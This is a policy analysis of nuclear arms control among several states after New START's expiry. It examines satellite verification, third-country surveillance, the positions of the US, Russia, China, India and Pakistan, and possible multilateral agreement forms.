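When a New START inspector counted the warheads on a missile, only the two governments learned the result. A missile in an open silo is visible to any country with a satellite overhead. Replacing inspections with displaying missiles to satellites, as Morić and Korda propose, would reveal more to third states than the treaty did.

The longer a display lasts, the more likely a third country's satellites are to see it. Suppose that country's optical satellites pass at random, once every two hours on average, in clear weather. By the same reasoning as for silo loading, the chance that at least one passes during the display is 8% if it lasts ten minutes and 86% if it lasts four hours. A host could open a silo door for ten minutes, but uncovering a missile's warheads would probably take much longer. The third country could also work out when American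 satellites were due and schedule its own to pass at about the same time.

Sensors bought to use against one rival create a similar problem. In 2016 the United States and South Korea agreed to deploy a missile defence battery against North Korea, and China objected that the battery's radar could reach deep into Chinese territory. A satellite in polar orbit passes over every country, whatever its owner's stated purpose. Software that finds North Korean launchers might need only a few extra training images to find Chinese ones, and China could not see the change.

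States can also pass images or findings to a partner. In *Flying under the radar*, Hendrickx (2026) traces the origin of a radar satellite that the Russian company L5 markets as Elsat-1. A factory code in another presentation identifies it as the Chinese satellite Chaohu-1. L5 advertises one-metre resolution and delivery within three to four hours, and may have taken direct control of the satellite in mid-2026. The images that Hendrickx describes show floods, pollution and wreckage, not missile bases. Still, if China promised Washington that it would photograph American bases less often, a Russian customer could order the pictures instead.

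An agreement could forbid the parties to pass on what they learn, but a breach would be hard to prove. Once software has combined several sources into a finding such as "eleven launchers at this base", the finding doesn't show whose satellite supplied the count. The United States has had an agreement to share geospatial data with India since 2020, so China has reason to wonder whether anything it shows Washington might reach India.

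A small nuclear power must expose a larger share of its force than a large one to give a rival the same assurance. Suppose a state has secretly altered a tenth of its missiles, and its rival wants a 90% chance of finding at least one altered missile through random checks. With 400 missiles, the rival must check 22, or 5.5% of the force. With 40 missiles, it must check 17, or 42%, which is nearly eight times the share. The smaller power also has fewer weapons to spare if the rival uses the information for an attack, as the earlier comparison of 20 launchers with 100 showed.

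A state outside an agreement can collect much of the information its members share and give nothing in return. If the United States and Russia displayed loaded silos to each other, China could learn which silos were loaded without opening any of its own. The two could keep their data exchanges secret and display only what outsiders probably know already, but those facts reassure least. Otherwise, they have to persuade the outsider to join.

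### The United States, Russia and China

Washington wants a broader agreement with more parties. The day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the top US arms control official, said a new agreement would have to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and deal with China's build-up. He did not explain what format the talks should take, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). A month earlier, President Trump had said he would make a deal with Russia without China. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026) reports that in September he called for three-way negotiations after President Xi's visit to Washington.

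The argument for including China is that its arsenal has grown quickly, from about 200 warheads in 2020 to 600 today by the Pentagon's count. There is also a strong case for dealing with Russia first. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate in February 2026 that facing China's build-up and a rapid Russian one at the same time would be harmful.

China officially objects to three-way disarmament talks with the United States and Russia because its force is much smaller than theirs. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such talks "unreasonable and unrealistic" in August 2025, according to The Standard's *China says trilateral nuclear disarmament talks with US Russia unreasonable*. Even the 1,500 warheads that the Pentagon once forecast for China in 2035 would be less than half the US stockpile, as the London Review of Books' *The Three Bomb Problem*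 points out.

This objection explains why China rejects numerical limits, but not why it also avoids launch notices and other measures that limit nothing. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing whose published survival model CSIS used to estimate Chinese losses, offers a historical explanation in *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025). During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each feared that the other might attack first out of fear, so both gained from hotlines and notifications. China, which was much weaker than either and had faced nuclear threats from both, worried mainly about whether it could retaliate at all.

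Test bans made China more suspicious of arms control. In Wu's account, Chinese leaders saw the superpowers finish their own tests and then write treaties to stop everyone else. When China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45, so the ban held China's weapons at a lower technical level. China came to see arms control as a tool for holding it back, and prioritized building its forces and keeping them secret.

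Secrecy can protect a small nuclear force by hiding which silos are loaded. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* argues that sudden openness might even be a bad sign, because it could mean China was giving up its defensive posture.

Wu argues that this tradition should change as China's forces grow, and that Beijing needs to give more weight to reassurance and to the interest all nuclear powers share in avoiding war. Unofficial talks with Americans once helped to train Chinese scholars and gave missile-force officers experience of such discussions, but the Pentagon stopped funding them in 2019. Wu wants the talks to continue and Washington to restrain its missile defences and accept that China can retaliate. Wu thinks public pressure only confirms the belief that arms control is a political weapon.

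The history is persuasive about the past but less so about China's current arsenal, which more than doubled in ten years. China's 2025 policy paper gave only a limited explanation of the build-up, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). Krepinevich notes that the Chinese term for deterrence, *weishe*, also covers coercing an opponent, which suggests that Beijing may want more than the ability to retaliate. If Wu is right, China should become more open as its forces become safer from attack. This is hard to test because American tracking is also improving, so China may remain insecure however many missiles it builds.

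China is also getting much better at watching others. Its armed forces can draw on more than 510 satellites with optical, radar or radio sensors, according to the US Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026). In *China's Remote Sensing*, Nurkin, Le Miere and colleagues (2024) rank China as a peer or near peer in military remote sensing, but the United States as the overall leader. They expect Chinese forces to use AI to detect objects and unusual patterns, which would make it easier to find mobile American units. The first document comes from the US military and the second from contractors for a congressional commission. Both the military and the commission have reasons to stress the threat, and neither document gives error rates for Chinese software.

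With these satellites, China could check many limits on American and Russian launchers without help. Some Chinese scholars already see a role for AI in arms control. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites a 2018 Tsinghua report that said AI could help verify disarmament and better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information where states do not trust each other. But official policy has become vaguer. A year after Xi and Biden affirmed human control over nuclear use, China's policy paper referred only to human control of "relevant weapon systems".

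### Russian help with China's missile warning

In October 2019, President Putin announced that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system. At the time, China had several long-range radars but no national system like Russia's or America's, according to *Russia Aiding China On Missile Early Warning System* (Dahlgren, 2019). In *How Cozy Is Russia and China’s Military Relationship?*, Trenin (2019) expected Russia to help with radars, satellites and data centres rather than sell China a complete system.

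Seven years later, Baev (2026), in *The Nuclear Dimension in Russia-China Strategic Partnership*, finds no material sign of advanced cooperation beyond limited joint exercises, the third of which was in December 2025. China's new radars do not resemble Russian ones, and China has about 1,300 satellites to Russia's 300, so it may no longer need much help. Baev, whose study the US European Command funded, accepts that secrecy could be hiding more cooperation. Four months later, Weiss, Dobrokhotov and Grozev (2026), in *Shooting Starlink*, reported on secret documents from Russian-Chinese military forums, including material on a joint air and missile defence project. These documents are a reason to doubt that cooperation has stalled, but a joint defence project need not involve sharing warning data.

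If Russia and China did share warnings, the effect on the United States would be mixed. A second set of sensors could help China reject a false alarm. But if each system produced one serious false alarm every ten years and each country passed its alarms to the other, both would face one about every five years. After a false alarm in Russia, American officials might have to convince Beijing as well as Moscow that no attack was under way, and Washington has less practice at such conversations with Beijing than with Moscow.

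The United States and China last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, though officials met quietly in 2026 about US claims that China had tested a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association reports that at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Xi did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. The omission may mean little, since Trump told Fox News that same morning that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons.

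Kühn (2020) published the views of three experts, one each on the United States, Russia and China. All three thought three-way arms control was possible, but mostly in the medium to long term. The new dialogue on nuclear risks has not brought it visibly closer.

### India, Pakistan and China

India and Pakistan have exchanged nuclear information regularly for decades, which the United States and China have never done. In 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Every 1 January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of the protected sites and their coordinates. The exchange went ahead in 2026, less than eight months after the two countries fought. The lists remain secret, so other states gain nothing from them.

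The lists help with reassurance more than with verification. They cover reactors, enrichment plants and other places that hold nuclear material, but not missile bases, and neither side may inspect the other's sites. Either government could use satellite images and software to find a large new plant in the other country, then check whether it appeared on the next list. A small or underground site would be easier to leave out undetected.

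A 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan requires at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. It does not cover cruise missiles, which both countries have. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to explain publicly what had happened.

India has no comparable nuclear agreements with China, which does not accept India as a nuclear-weapon state. Yet India's arsenal is meant to deter China as well as Pakistan. Krepinevich expects that a much larger Chinese force could lead India to build more weapons, and that Pakistan might then do the same. Pakistan cannot tell from a satellite image of a new long-range Indian missile that India built it to deter China. If India opened its launchers for Chinese satellites to photograph, China might share the images with Pakistan, its partner.

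Access to intelligence is uneven. India builds and launches its own optical and radar satellites. Pakistan has fewer satellites and has relied on China to launch them and build some of them. AI can help Pakistan interpret commercial images cheaply, but only if a supplier will sell it the images during a crisis. Outsiders know little about either country's use of AI in nuclear intelligence. Saalman finds that Indian officials are reluctant to discuss nuclear uses of AI, and that official documents focus on drones, borders and conventional war. India has not endorsed the 2024 blueprint on military AI, although Pakistan has.

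The fighting of May 2025 tested these arrangements. Within four days, India had struck deep inside Pakistan, including the strike near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. A senior Indian general, Rahul Singh, later said that China had given Pakistan live information on Indian deployments. Pakistan's army chief denied that it had outside help, and no published evidence has settled the matter. If Singh was right, a promise by Pakistan to limit its own surveillance would do little to reassure India.

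Rumours also spread that India had hit a suspected warhead store in the Kirana Hills, near the Pakistani air base at Sargodha. The Indian air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. The agency's statement was reassuring about public safety but did not show whether a missile had struck the hills, since a strike would not necessarily release radiation. India and Pakistan had no shared source of images that could have answered the question.

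An ordinary telephone hotline between the two armies did help. On 10 May their directors of military operations used it to agree to stop firing. Notifications and lists had not prevented the conflict, and better intelligence might not have either.

### Britain, France and North Korea

Russia wants any wider agreement to count British and French weapons, because both countries are American allies. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general quoted in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026), objects that the exchange of inspections would be unequal. If Russia inspected Britain's few submarines, he asks, "do they get to inspect our entire arsenal?" Britain has the opposite worry, because it keeps all its nuclear weapons on four submarines and a photograph of three in port shows that only one can be at sea.

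According to Perry World House, French President Emmanuel Macron announced a larger nuclear arsenal in March 2026, along with a policy of "forward deterrence" to protect other European states. If French nuclear-capable aircraft began to use allied bases, Russia would want to monitor those bases too, and the host countries would have to consent to any displays.

North Korea is unlikely to join any agreement soon, and it gives the United States a reason to keep improving its ability to find mobile launchers. An American promise to track launchers less closely would therefore need an exception for North Korea. That exception could make the promise worthless to China, which can't be sure that the United States would use its tracking ability only against North Korea.

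### What form could an agreement take?

An agreement among several nuclear powers could take at least four forms. Each deals with a different part of the problem.

| Form | What it solves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Linked bilateral deals | Each pair can set limits and checks that suit its forces | Outsiders can watch the displays, and one state's build-up can undo another pair's deal |
| A shared minimum of data | Every member gives and receives the same information | The most vulnerable state decides how little that is |
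| An open political arrangement | States with very different forces can join without equal limits | No clear line between keeping and breaking a promise |
| A multilateral monitoring body | States with few satellites get the same evidence as the rest | Disputes over what the evidence means, and a possible help to attackers |

The Arms Control Association's *The Three-Competitor Future* favours something close to linked bilateral deals. The United States would first keep verifiable limits with Russia while deepening its talks with China, which might accept limits later. Each deal would need a way to respond to the third state. The "escalator clause" in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 let Britain, the United States and Japan exceed their limits if an outsider's new warships threatened them. A modern version might raise the American and Russian limits if China's force passed a certain size.

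Such a clause would depend heavily on intelligence. If it took effect at 1,000 Chinese warheads, Washington could announce that its analysts had counted 1,050, and Moscow might be unable to check. A threshold based on silos would be easier to verify, but China could cross it by building silos and leaving them empty. The parties would have to choose between counting warheads, which matter militarily, and counting silos, which they can all see.

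Missile-launch notices are the best existing example of a shared minimum. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and India all belong to the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement from 2002 that includes such notices. Russia and China signed their own notification agreement in 2009, and India and Pakistan also have one. On paper, these agreements cover 12 of the 36 pairs of nuclear-armed states, but not the United States and China. One centre that passed every notice to all nine states would be simpler than 24 new agreements. A notice of a test also reveals almost nothing about where a country hides its other launchers or how many it has.

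Brookings prefers an open political arrangement among the five largest nuclear powers that India, Pakistan and Israel could also join. Members would exchange data, describe their plans, including those for missile defence, and accept rough benchmarks instead of legal ceilings. Monitors would check whether each country's forces were developing as it had described. AI-enabled analysis suits this task fairly well because software can track construction at hundreds of known sites, and the task doesn't require an exact warhead count. But a state could describe its plans so vaguely that almost any build-up would fit them.

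A firmer version would be the freeze proposed by the Arms Control Association, in which the five would stop enlarging their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles while they negotiate. Satellites could check the limit on forces much better than the limit on warheads. China would find a freeze hard to accept because it would preserve American and Russian superiority, much as Wu says the test ban did. Gottemoeller suggests a looser framework, with no numbers or dates, that would commit the three largest powers to pursue disarmament talks. It would be easier to sign but would leave monitors nothing to check.

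A multilateral monitoring body would help most where access to intelligence is unequal, as in South Asia. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network shows how such a body can handle an accusation. In February 2026 US officials said that China had carried out a secret nuclear test in June 2020 and tried to muffle the shock. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban treaty organisation, confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart on 22 June 2020. The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so Floyd said the data could not establish their cause. An on-site inspection might have established it, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force.

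This answer was useful even though it settled nothing, because it kept the United States from presenting the seismic record as proof and China from denying that the events had happened. A body that monitored launchers could do the same if it published what its software could detect. But it would need to keep its satellites safe. In May 2026, according to the U.S. Space Force, Russia moved four military satellites close to a Western commercial radar satellite that Ukraine was using. A shared body that bought images from the same companies could lose access to those images in a war between two of its members.

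The forms could be combined. All nine states could exchange launch notices, while the United States and Russia showed the more sensitive displays only to each other and kept them as short as possible. India and Pakistan could add missile garrisons to their annual lists, if each trusted the other not to pass them on. Each would lose some protection, but would lose the least by starting with garrisons the other already knows about.

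The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises already have a forum, the P5 process. In 2022 a Chinese official, Fu Cong, proposed that it also discuss missile defence, space and AI, The Japan Times (2022) reported. The five consulted again in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), but since 2010 the forum has produced no concrete results on arms control. It also excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, so it covers only 10 of the 36 pairs of nuclear-armed states.
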